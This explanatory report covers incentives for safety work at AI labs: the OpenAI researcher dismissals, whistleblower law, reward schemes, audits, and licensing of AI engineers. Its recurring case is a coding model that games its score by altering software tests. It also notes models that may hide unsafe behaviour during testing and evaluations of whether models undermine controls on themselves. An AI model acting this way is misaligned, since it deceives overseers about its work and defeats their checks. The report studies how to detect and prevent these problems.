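OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the incident. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company adds that each had violated policy more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company has not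 made the specific violations public.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak says that the only reason OpenAI gave him was the way he had communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing. Balesni says he was told that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she was told that it was because she had opened an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three say that Wang had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the accidental click within minutes. They deny leaking to the press, and say that the rules for working with outside investigators were still being developed during the investigation.

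Outsiders cannot settle this, because an employer may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private and three people who have just lost their jobs are not neutral witnesses. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), written by whistleblower advocates, points out that the timing looked bad, since the news broke two days after OpenAI's president had signed a pledge to work with an outside evaluator. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to end the work with METR, but in November OpenAI named METR as one of four outside assessors it would admit.

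The dismissals affect colleagues in much the same way whoever is right. Korbak and colleagues write that if last month's normal conduct is now grounds for dismissal, everyone has to guess where the line is. A researcher who cannot tell which act got three people fired will avoid everything that resembles it, including conversations that the company wants to happen. OpenAI could reduce this overcaution without conceding anything about the three cases by publishing exactly what staff may share with evaluators and who can approve an exception.

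### What whistleblower laws protect

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing employees for certain reports. Any employee may tell the government, or someone inside the company with the authority to act, that the company is breaking the law, including by violating its own published safety framework. Staff who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents may also report a danger when the company is breaking no law. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who reports through it, and brief the board every quarter.

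LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the danger must involve a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a few listed kinds. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, covers significant harm to one person. In the ten-day case, a model that alters software tests would almost certainly not meet SB 53's threshold, so the team would be protected only if the company had also broken a law or its own framework.

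The whistleblower protections in California's AI safety law cover only employees. Early drafts also covered contractors, board members and corporate officers, but the last amendment removed them, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. LawAI notes that laboratories often hire contractors to test their models, and that outside evaluators get no protection either. It is also unclear which employees count as dealing with critical risks. They might be a few specialists or everyone who works on security.

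The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating against an employee, while other breaches of SB 53 carry fines of up to $1 million each. A large developer has revenue of more than $500 million a year, so the risk that the employee will sue for damages probably deters it more than the fine does.

SB 53 also limits who may receive a report to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities and people with suitable authority inside the company. Outside evaluators such as METR are not on the list, so a researcher who tells one more than the employer wanted cannot clearly rely on this law, even if the employer invited the evaluator.

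European rules cover more forms of retaliation. Signatories of the EU code promise not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information about severe risks, and Kodama and Chen quote a definition of retaliation that includes negative evaluations as well as dismissal. This matters because bad performance reviews are a much more common punishment than dismissal. From August 2026, the EU's Whistleblowing Directive also gives enforceable protection, but only to people whose contracts fall under EU law, which leaves out most researchers in San Francisco.

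The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill, would cover contractors as well as employees. In a July 2026 paper of the same name, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues warned that the bill could still leave out both contractors who evaluate models and employees who report breaches of state AI laws.

### Whether the penalties must go first

The small model adds a person's own motive for unmeasured work, m, to any reward, r, and subtracts any expected penalty for that work, p, giving m + r − p. In the model, therefore, removing a penalty has the same effect as adding an equal reward, and it makes no difference which comes first.

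In practice, the penalty for reporting a safety problem grows with the problem's importance. Suppose a laboratory pays $5,000 for each confirmed problem, and two of its engineers each have $1 million in unvested shares. One finds a small bug, reports it at no risk to the job, and collects the money. The other finds a flaw that would delay the launch, and thinks that reporting it would add two percentage points to the chance of losing the job before the shares vest. The expected loss is $20,000, so that engineer keeps quiet. The laboratory now receives plenty of reports, all of them minor, and its managers conclude that the model is in good shape. This is worse than having no scheme, because without one the managers could at least see that people weren't reporting problems.

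A bonus for raising doubts also depends on trust, because no court can enforce the promise to pay it. People who have just watched unexplained dismissals will not believe that promise.

When a report could stop a launch, protecting the person who makes it has to come first. A company can write the rules down before a dispute, and have someone outside the launch's chain of command review any dismissal or poor rating of a person who recently raised a concern. It cannot offer immunity, because safety staff handle secrets that could do harm in the wrong hands, and the company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks them.

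Most neglected safety work is more routine than this, though. Nobody punishes an engineer for wanting to spend a week on altered tests, but the work earns no recognition, while the score does. Whistleblower laws don't give the team more time for it either. A laboratory can start rewarding this kind of work immediately.

### Credit for problems that people report

The simplest reward is a payment for finding a problem. The company bases it on a written report whose findings others can reproduce, and staff outside the product team confirm the problem and grade its severity. Many companies already pay outsiders this way for security flaws, and according to the Future of Life Institute, Meta's scheme also covers some catastrophic risks.

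People can game such a scheme by splitting one problem into five reports or by saving their findings for the next bonus round. The worst abuse is creating a flaw to report it, which is easy for someone who writes the code. Paying according to how serious a problem is, rather than how many reports someone files, removes the gain from splitting. The company should still pay people who report their own honest mistakes, since they often know about them first, but it might pay them less than a colleague who reports the same mistake.

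This reward does not cover a careful search that finds nothing, or a search that ends without identifying a cause. Both outcomes are quite likely in the ten-day case, where a team rewarded for each finding would have reason to drop a hard question for an easier one.

### Panels that grade the reasoning

A panel can reward a good search whatever it finds. The company bases the reward on a memo, written before the model's release, that explains what the team checked, what it still doubts and what it recommends. Three or more people from other teams grade the reasoning. If they finish before the release, they cannot judge the decision by its result.

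Teams can game a panel by writing well, since a polished memo about a shallow investigation may be graded above rough notes on a thorough one, and any AI model can now do the polishing. The panel should choose one or two claims from each memo and repeat the checks behind them. Reviewers may also trade favours by giving generous grades to people who will soon grade them, so the company should draw the panel at random and keep the grades confidential.

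The memo can also include forecasts, so the company can reward staff for estimating risk correctly. Suppose each member states the probability that customers will report altered tests within three months. The company later pays $10,000 × (1 − e²), where e is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if customers report altered tests and 0 if they don't. A member's expected payment is always highest when they state the probability they believe. A member who believes the probability is 30% can expect $7,900 by saying so, but only $7,275 by saying 5% to please a manager.

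But shading the truth costs only $625, and a manager's goodwill could easily be worth more. The rule also works only for events that are fairly common and that somebody will record, so a company can learn nothing useful from it about a catastrophe with a one-in-10,000 chance. And the forecaster may be able to influence the outcome, for example by making it harder for customers to complain.

### Random deep audits

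A company can check a few decisions thoroughly instead of checking all of them lightly. The auditors come from other parts of the company or from outside, and have full access to the code, test logs, messages and people involved. The releases they examine are chosen at random, so an audit doesn't imply that something went wrong.

The hospital reviews show why it is worth assigning several reviewers to each decision, even if fewer decisions are reviewed. Suppose a laboratory makes 40 release decisions a year and can afford 40 reviews. If one reviewer judges each decision, with the 0.35 reliability typical of a single hospital review, the bonuses will depend largely on who did the reviewing. If eight reviewers judge each of five decisions, reliability rises to about 0.81. The laboratory can then replace a $10,000 bonus for every good decision with an $80,000 bonus for every good decision that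 it audits. A careful team has the same expected reward, and the bonuses are based on far more reliable judgements.

Many people would dislike a one-in-eight chance of a large bonus, so the company may have to pay somewhat more on average. Staff can game the audits by writing every message with an auditor in mind and voicing their real doubts only in person. The auditors should therefore give credit for a doubt that somebody wrote down and followed up, and mark a team down when people recall an important worry that is missing from the record.

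### Shares that depend on a harm-free period

AI laboratories pay heavily in shares, which normally vest, or are earned, in stages. A laboratory could withhold some shares until a model has run for, say, two years without causing serious harm. The company would watch for harm, and a committee of the board would decide whether an incident counts as serious.

Most staff would have very little financial incentive to take extra care. If an engineer has $500,000 at stake, and extra care lowers the chance of serious harm by a tenth of a percentage point, that care is worth $500 to the engineer. The incentive to hide harm would be much larger. If 200 people each have $500,000 at stake, anyone who reports an incident costs the group $100 million. The building site's injury bonus creates the same incentive to hide harm, but with less money at stake.

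Competition also pushes laboratories to give employees shares sooner. In December 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had stopped making new employees wait six months for their first shares. A company can also use shares it is able to withhold to control its staff. Until 2024, OpenAI used its exit papers to threaten departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. It dropped the terms after they became public.

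A narrower rule avoids most of this. The company would cancel shares only if someone concealed a harm or a serious warning, and never over a harm that staff had reported promptly. The rule suits the few senior people who can stop a release.

### Separate promotion tracks

A laboratory could promote safety researchers through a separate committee that reviews several years of work and has no stake in launch dates. This applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to give measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. The committee could give credit for an eight-month investigation that led to one unglamorous fix.

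A separate safety track gives ambitious people a reason to relabel their work. Research that makes models follow instructions better often makes them both safer and more useful, so the same project can go to whichever committee is more lenient. The safety committee may also start counting papers. More seriously, the track may become marginal, with lower pay and less information about what the company is about to release. Barkett and colleagues identify this kind of separation as a reason warnings fail to reach decision-makers. Equal pay at each grade is easy to check, but a harder and better test is whether people from the safety track ever go on to run a product.

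### Standards for conferences and funders

Conferences and funders control publication, prizes and grants, which an employer does not. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for AI safety research, with a three-level scoring scheme that conferences and funders could use. Reviewers would examine the data, methods and documents behind a safety claim. Researchers who cannot publish everything because the details are dangerous or confidential would choose from four levels of disclosure.

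In a small pilot, Navaie examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Nine discussed their remaining risks or uncertainties, but none cited an independent check of its main claim, such as a replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the system. This suggests that independent checks are needed most. Navaie coded the papers alone and the sample is tiny, but even allowing for chance, the share of alignment papers that cite such a check is unlikely to exceed 28%.

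The gap is an understandable response to incentives, since writing a paragraph on limitations takes an afternoon and a replication takes months. A scoring scheme that gave points for paragraphs would have the same problem. Two raters who applied the scheme to eight papers agreed well (kappa 0.79, against 0.45 for the hospital reviewers), but it is easier to agree on whether a document contains something than on whether the work was good.

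Researchers who disclose more than their rivals also expose more weaknesses, and may have their papers rejected as a result. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, already instructs reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations. A funder could also reward that honesty by setting aside part of each grant to pay a different group to check the result.

### When safety gets a score of its own

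Another approach is to start measuring the task that has gone unmeasured. The Future of Life Institute does this for whole companies. In July 2026 seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a questionnaire. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Grades like these let outsiders compare companies, and the experts set their own weights, so a company can't calculate the easiest way to get a B. But the index rewards paperwork. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company returned the institute's questionnaire. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, which helped their grades, though the reviewers judged that OpenAI's record did not match its policy. The institute acknowledges that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture. Three months later, OpenAI's staff could not learn from the published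 policy why three colleagues had gone.

A public count of how often AI agents cheat on tasks would come closer to the ten-day case. An outside tester could run every leading model through the same 25 scenarios and publish the share of runs in which each one cheated.

With such a figure, managers of the team with the altered tests could put cheating on the same chart as the coding score. The effect of a fix would appear next to competitors' results, so work that used to go unrewarded would be measured.

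Teams would then shift effort from whatever remains unmeasured to improving the new number. A team could train the model on situations like the 25 scenarios until it behaves well in those and no others. Navaie warns that advanced models may hide unsafe behaviour during tests, in which case a good result could even be a bad sign. A low rate also doesn't explain why the model cheats, which is what the team wanted to find out. Even at a rate of 1%, a model that handles a million tasks a day would cheat in 10,000 of them, if customers' tasks resembled the scenarios. The tester could make the measure useful for longer by keeping some scenarios secret and replacing them often.

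### A design for the ten working days

Suppose the team's model passes 365 of the 500 tasks on the coding benchmark (73%) but altered the tests in 15 of those passes. The company could handle the ten days as follows.

| Day | What happens | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An engineer files a one-page objection, and all work on the score stops | Any member of the team |
| 3 | The company answers the objection in writing | A manager outside the launch |
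| 1–7 | The team investigates and recounts the score without the 15 passes | The team |
| 8 | The team submits a memo with its findings, doubts and forecasts | The team |
| 9 | Three reviewers grade the reasoning and repeat one of the checks | A random draw from other teams |
| 10 | The company releases, limits or postpones the model | An executive whose bonus does not depend on the launch |

The written answer comes from Barkett and colleagues, who want objections to have a formal standing that managers cannot quietly ignore. The rule for day 10 also comes from them, and it puts the burden of proof back where NASA first had it. The executive needs evidence that the release is safe enough and cannot rely on a lack of proof that it's dangerous.

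The recount sets the published score at 350 out of 500, or 70%. Nobody then gains from protecting the altered tests. Team members receive no bonus for this model's score, but each can earn up to $10,000 for the panel's grade, and one release in eight goes to a deep audit that can earn a good team much more. The executive and the launch managers lose deferred shares if they hid a warning. For the next year, nobody can dismiss the engineer who objected, or rate them poorly, without the agreement of a reviewer outside the launch.

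People would still find ways around it. A team behind on its score could file an objection to escape the pressure, although the panel would probably notice a weak one. A manager could let staff know that objections are unwelcome, so the company also needs an anonymous channel. Ten days may also be too short. The EU code recommends that evaluators of severe risks have at least 20 business days with a model before its release.

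The company also gives up the two points it might have gained and the three it thought it had, while a competitor may publish an inflated score the same week.

Day 10 is the weakest point because it depends on an executive who can refuse a release. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of top management. If no executive has that authority, a company in a hurry can ignore the memo and the grades.

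With it, even a disappointing investigation is useful. If the cause is still unclear on day 8, the executive can release the model without the ability to edit test files, publish the 70% figure, and give the team more time. The team can still earn its full bonus.

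## The case for and against licensing AI engineers

An executive who refuses a release on day 10 can point only to the company's own rules, which the company can change. A licence would add a rule that the company can't change. If a hospital tells a doctor to see twice as many patients a day, the doctor can answer that rushing them would be malpractice. The hospital gains little by asking another doctor, who could also lose their licence. Sharma wants AI engineers to be able to give the same answer.

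### Sharma's argument

Sharma makes the full case in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). It rests on four premises.

1. Engineers' decisions cause or prevent the harm. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, developers produced hundreds of AI tools to help with diagnosis and prediction, some of them in under four weeks. Later studies found basic errors in how they had trained and tested the tools, and judged none of them ready for real patients. Hospitals were already using some.
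2. A licence would change those decisions, because it would give engineers duties to the public and a ground for refusing orders.
3. Engineers can write standards for their own field and enforce them on each other.
4. Nobody else can do the job alone. Companies are in a race, governments lack the expertise, and people who sue technology companies seldom win.

Sharma concludes that anyone who builds commercial AI products should need a licence. A federal board would issue it, investigate complaints from colleagues and the public, and revoke it for serious failings. The board would also decide what counts as AI engineering, including whether collecting data or testing models does. Academic research and open-source work would be exempt, much as a scientist who studies new treatments in a laboratory is not practising medicine.

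A critic can agree that engineers' decisions matter and still prefer to regulate the product, since regulating the product also changes what engineers do. Sharma replies that inspecting only the finished product is too late, because even its developers can't say exactly how it reaches its answers.

Gosier (2026), in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers*, reports a more gradual version of the proposal. In an October 2026 interview, Sharma said that a profession would let engineers dissent from an order without resigning. But she said it was not a quick fix "like passing a law that AI engineers need licenses", because engineers first need to meet, share information and learn from each other. The three researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed had no professional body that could judge whether their contacts with outside evaluators were proper.

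### What two professional bodies want

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) represents licensed engineers in the United States. BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, made its own call in a speech by its deputy president, Emma Logan, as O'Sullivan reports in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (2026). The three proposals differ in whom they cover and what they call for.

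| Proposal | Who it covers | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma | People who build commercial AI products | A compulsory federal licence |
| NSPE | People who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety | The standards of a professional engineering licence |
| BCS | People who build AI systems and people who check them | Ethical standards, training and independent scrutiny, with no call for a compulsory licence |

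Sharma's licence might miss an engineer at a water company who installs a model built by somebody else, but NSPE's wording would cover that engineer. It might not cover the team in the ten-day case, because a coding model affects public safety only when a customer uses software it wrote to run something like a hospital ward, and the team may never learn of that.

Logan was mostly concerned with assurance, which means checking whether an AI system does what its supplier claims. BCS leads a consortium that the British government set up to help build an assurance profession. In a BCS survey, four out of five members said they wanted recognised ethical training or certification. This shows demand among people who had already joined a professional body, but it is weak evidence of what engineers at the leading laboratories want.

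Both organisations would probably gain members or influence if their proposals succeeded, just as many accountants would probably benefit from stricter entry rules. Their arguments still depend on whether the premises are true.

### Whether one person decides

Dozens of people shape an AI model, and each can say that any harm came from someone else's work. Sharma answers with the example of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, where a walkway collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved a design change to a part he was not managing, assuming that the colleague in charge of it would catch any mistake. He later argued that each engineer was responsible only for their own work.

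A conduct committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers disagreed, holding that the engineer who approves the final design with their seal is responsible for the whole structure. Sharma would likewise hold the person who gives final approval to an AI product responsible for everything from the choice of data to the safety tests.

The comparison is only partly fair. The change in Kansas City doubled the load on a connection, which a competent engineer could have calculated by hand. No such calculation would reveal that a model alters tests. Choi (2024) explains why in *AI Malpractice*. Developers choose the model's structure, its data and a few settings, then an automatic process trains it. If they dislike the result, they change something and try again. Whoever signs off on a model can answer for the evidence they asked for, but hardly for everything the model later does.

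Sharma points out that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work, and that malpractice law already divides blame within medical teams. This is a good but limited reply. A named signer would also have a reason to ask about the altered tests, which nobody has when responsibility is spread across many people.

Whether a licence helps engineers to refuse orders depends on how many people a manager can ask. Suppose any one of 20 engineers can approve a release, and each has a 90% chance of refusing an unsafe one. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 refuse is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so a manager who keeps asking gets an approval about 88% of the time. If licensing raised each engineer's chance of refusing to 99%, the manager would still succeed about 18% of the time. With a single designated signer who refuses 90% of the time, the manager would succeed only 10% of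 the time.

Real engineers talk to each other, and an engineer finds it easier to refuse after three others have done so. Sharma hopes to create this culture. Even so, a rule about who may sign seems more effective here than licensing every engineer.

### Which standard peers would apply

Licensing boards and courts both need a standard for judging people. Choi asks which standard courts should use for AI modellers, the people who choose the data and settings and train the model. For example, a customer might sue after its payroll system fails because the model altered the tests that should have caught the fault.

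| Rule | What the court asks | What happens to a careful team that did not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Did the model cause the harm? | The developer pays anyway |
| Reasonable care | Would a sensible team have investigated? | A jury decides, and may find the whole industry too lax |
| Customary care | Did the team do what competent teams do? | The team wins if a respected school of practitioners would also have released the model |

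According to Choi, an occupation should get the customary standard when its practitioners have to use judgement because the science is uncertain, bad outcomes happen even to competent practitioners, and society can't do without the service. Doctors meet all three conditions. A jury that saw only the patients who died would find it too easy to blame their doctors, and people might stop practising medicine.

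AI modellers clearly meet the condition about bad outcomes. It is less clear whether they meet the one about judgement. They make fewer choices than ordinary software developers and have better metrics for comparing results, so experts may eventually agree on what counts as good work. But many of their choices still come from trial and error. On the necessity condition, Choi thought in 2024 that society could manage without AI services. He compared them to air travel in the early twentieth century, when the law made aviators pay for crashes regardless of fault, and therefore favoured strict liability for the time being. As AI became essential, courts could move to reasonable care where experts agree and customary care where they don't.

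The point about necessity has become outdated fastest, since far more people and businesses now rely on AI. But strict liability has an advantage missing from Choi's test, which is that the court never has to judge how careful anyone was, so it doesn't matter that care is hard to measure. However, the customer must still prove that the model caused the failure, and it is the company that pays. Strict liability changes how the team spends its ten days only if managers expect these costs and reward the people who prevent them.

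Sharma maintains that courts will refuse to apply customary care to AI engineers unless the engineers have a licensing scheme. Choi considers a licence neither necessary nor sufficient. Choi has the stronger historical argument, because courts created the malpractice rule when medical and legal education was still rudimentary, and in some cases they have since stopped deferring to architects and engineers, who do have licences.

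A more basic difficulty is that a custom has to exist before anyone can follow it. Sharma treats the field's immaturity as a reason to start, and her model is the psychiatrists' diagnostic manual. Thousands of experts spent six years drafting and testing that manual, so an equivalent for AI engineers that took as long and came out today would have been started before ChatGPT existed.

A shorter code could begin with conduct that is easy to prove, since that is mostly what disciplinary boards punish. It might forbid engineers from publishing a score they know includes altered tests, and require them to answer a colleague's written objection before release. The ACM's general code changed none of the decisions in the experiment with developers, but these rules are more specific. They would not settle how many days to spend on an investigation, but they would at least stop a team from hiding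 the need for one.

### What the licence would be worth

A licence deters misconduct only if losing it is expensive. Suppose an engineer earns $600,000 a year at an AI company and could earn $250,000 in ordinary software work. Over 20 years, with future income discounted at 5%, the licence is worth about $4.4 million. If staying silent about a serious flaw carries a 2% chance of losing the licence, the expected loss is $87,000. The engineer with unvested shares expected to lose only $20,000 by reporting such a flaw, so an engineer who cared only about money would report it.

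If the engineer could instead earn $580,000 in work that needs no licence, at home or abroad, the licence would be worth only about $250,000, and a 2% chance of losing it would have an expected cost of $5,000. The same engineer would then keep quiet. High pay could make an AI licence a stronger bond than a doctor's, but only if engineers have few ways to work without one.

Sharma's exemptions leave several gaps. A company could move its most aggressive work into a research division, and anyone could build a product on a model released by an exempt open-source group. Research can also cause harm before there is a product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A licence limited to commercial products might not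 have covered the people running the agents involved.

The proponents' best reply is that the law could regulate sales as well as workers. An engineer who designs a building for Ohio generally needs an Ohio licence, even if the drawings come from elsewhere. Similarly, the law could require a licensed engineer to approve any model that a company sells in the United States, and the board could extend its definition of practice to the training of very large models. These rules would cover a foreign company with American customers, but not a model that people download for free, and Sharma herself notes that comparably powerful models are coming out of China.

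### Who would sit on the board

Sharma takes the risk of capture seriously. Doctors who control licensing boards have kept nurses out of work that nurses could do, and underfunded boards have left poor care unpunished. She proposes a well-funded board that includes members of the public and equal numbers of practising and non-practising engineers. A separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the standards, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for accountants.

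Sharma also relies on antitrust law, because the Supreme Court has allowed the Commission to act against boards that practitioners use to shut out competitors. But that ruling concerned a state board, and she wants a federal one. Antitrust law generally doesn't apply to federal agencies, so this safeguard would probably not work without new legislation.

Conflicts of interest would be harder to avoid on a licensing board for AI engineers than on a medical board. A family doctor gains nothing when the board suspends another family doctor 200 miles away. But only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so a board member from one of them would often be judging a direct competitor's staff, and would see the competitor's secrets in the process. A former employee may still own shares in the company. Choi cites a 2019 estimate that the world had as few as 22,000 highly trained AI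 specialists. There are surely more now, but few of them both know frontier work well and have no stake in it.

A licensing board could require its members to sell their shares and wait a year or two before moving between the board and industry. These rules would reduce financial conflicts of interest but do less about friendship or ambition. Public members have no such ties, though they would depend on the engineers to explain each case.

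The board's entry rules would not necessarily improve anyone's work. Licensing helped when it taught midwives hygiene, but requiring an extra year of college did little for accountants. An AI exam would be more like the midwives' training if it covered a few practices that clearly prevent harm, while a required master's degree would mainly keep people out of the profession.

### When AI systems write the code

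A licence certifies a person, but AI systems now do much of the work that the person signs. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that licensing provides no way to describe this division of work. The law still requires a licensed engineer to approve a bridge, but if software produced most of the analysis, it is no longer clear what the engineer attests to by signing.

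A signature can become meaningless simply because there is too much code to review. Suppose AI agents write 60,000 lines of code a week for a team, and a person can carefully review 300 lines an hour. Reading it all would take 200 hours, or a full working week for five people. The signer will rely on automated tests instead, and in the ten-day case the model has been altering the tests.

Licensing keeps out people who lack knowledge, which matters less when anyone can get expert answers from a model. It also discourages misconduct by putting the licence holder's career at risk. An AI agent has no career to lose, so it becomes more useful to have a licensed person who must answer for its work.

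Lovén suggests three ways to adapt licensing. A credential could cover one kind of AI-assisted work, just as pilots need a separate rating for some types of aircraft. A licence holder could be strictly liable for whatever they sign. Or an authority could certify the whole working process, including the software, instead of the person.

Few people would sign off on a frontier model under strict personal liability if they could lose their house over a mistake. Sharma expects employers to buy malpractice insurance for their engineers, as hospitals do for doctors. The insurer would then pay the damages, leaving the licence and any checks the insurer demands to keep the signer careful. Certifying the process avoids this problem but requires a competent inspector.

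### The licence that software engineers did not take

Software engineers have already had this debate. Texas began to license them in 1998. In 1999 the ACM's council opposed licensing as premature, arguing that nobody knew how to guarantee reliable software, so a licence would give the public an assurance that no exam could back up. The ACM had been working with another association, the IEEE Computer Society, to define what software engineers should know, but it left the project in 2000 because the work had become too closely tied to licensing.

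The council of American engineering boards introduced a professional exam in software engineering in 2013. Only 81 people took it in the first five sittings. The council held the last sitting in April 2019 and dropped the exam for lack of candidates.

Very few software engineers had any reason to sit the licensing exam, because most states let a company's employees design its products without a licence and employers did not ask for one. Opponents can fairly say that the profession considered licensing and declined it, but the rejection of a licence that hardly anybody needed can't show whether a compulsory one would have made software safer.

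The ACM's objection about knowledge is the more serious one for AI. Choi is more hopeful about AI modelling than about ordinary software, because a model's performance on a sample of cases gives some evidence of how it will perform on similar cases, whereas a program can fail at any line. This hope depends on the model behaving in use as it does in tests, so it applies poorly to a model that cheats on tests.

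### Licensing the signature, or naming an executive

A narrower law could license only the people who approve a release. Each large company might have a few dozen of them, and the board would not have to decide whether someone who cleans data is an AI engineer. In the ten-day case, the executive who decides on day 10 would hold the licence. This answers the objection about large teams, and it would stop a manager from asking 20 engineers in turn until one agrees.

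The company would still choose its signer, and could choose someone unlikely to refuse. Disclosure rules like those in auditing could partly address this. American listed companies have to disclose when they change auditors and whether they had recently disagreed with the previous one. A similar rule could require an AI company to tell the board whenever a signer refuses to sign or loses the role. The board might then look more closely at a signer who has not refused in five years.

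Naming accountable executives, as Britain does in its banks, takes less preparation than licensing engineers. The executive needs no engineering exam, and a regulator can write down its expectations without waiting for a professional custom to form. But this approach requires a regulator with the power to approve and punish executives, and AI companies in the United States have no such regulator. The rule also doesn't directly help an engineer whose objections the executive ignores.

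### Accrediting the auditors first

Another approach is to begin with the people who check the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts with access to confidential information verify AI companies' claims about safety and security. The auditors would examine how each company makes decisions as well as how its models behave.

The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. At the second, they have more access, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier developers generally and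 the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

Auditors would earn accreditation in tiers, with separate endorsements for specialties. A firm might qualify to test a model for cyberattack risks, for example, but not to judge a company's safety culture. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would oversee these firms and could revoke their accreditation. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. The government would approve the non-profit's standards.

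As in other occupations, accreditation is a certification if companies may hire anyone they like, and a licence if the law requires them to hire an accredited auditor. Starting with the voluntary form risks the same problem as the privacy seals, because a company that pays for its own audit can look for an easy one. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to prevent such shopping, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also call for other ways to pay auditors, but say these still need to be worked out.

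Starting with auditors has a practical advantage over licensing every engineer, because there are few auditors and their whole job is to make the kind of judgement a licensing board would later need. Several auditors could assess the same release separately, which would show how far they agree before anyone's career depended on their assessments. If they agreed on what a team should do about altered tests, the field would have the start of an accepted practice.

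An auditor can't replace a profession, though, because it doesn't protect engineers who object and can't stop a release unless a law or contract gives it that power. Some people who worked on the proposal also come from organisations that would do the audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

Accreditation would also have to cover the auditors' own security. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An auditor who works with unreleased models would be a more valuable target.

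### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Two companies have begun giving outsiders internal access without waiting for accreditation. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports.

OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors and sets rules on conflicts of interest, waiting periods and publication. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo Research may publicly explain the limits on its work, so readers can judge whether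 those limits could explain a failure to find problems.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. One question is how well those tests detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by cheating, for example by altering the tests used to score it. An evaluator working on site could ask the team in the ten-day case what it had noticed, a question that an outsider with access only to the finished model would not know to ask.

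OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot looks much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the access falls short, but welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily. Because the programme is voluntary, OpenAI could end it when the pilots end.

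### Auditors by 31 December

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a two-page accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: safeguards on the models, an internal team that checks the safeguards, an independent auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members who receive the reports. The accord creates no legal duty, but Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

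The accord had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that SpaceX (which now owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since accepted.

| By | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
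| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls, and try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance |

None of these dates is a deadline for an auditor to finish. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet, a modest commitment that covers only the meeting.

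The companies agreed to the dates on 3 December, which left them four weeks to hire auditors. The published commitments set no qualifications for auditors, and good evaluators are scarce. If each of the six companies hired four teams the size of Apollo Research's, they would need 144 people. A company could meet its deadline by hiring a firm that has never examined a frontier model.

Congress could make audits compulsory or create a licence, but had done neither by early December 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) mentions the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan in June. No bill on frontier AI had become law since, and the main proposals dealt with companies and their models, not engineers' credentials. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments use their purchasing in the meantime. An agency that buys AI for hospitals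 or defence could insist on an audit before signing a contract.
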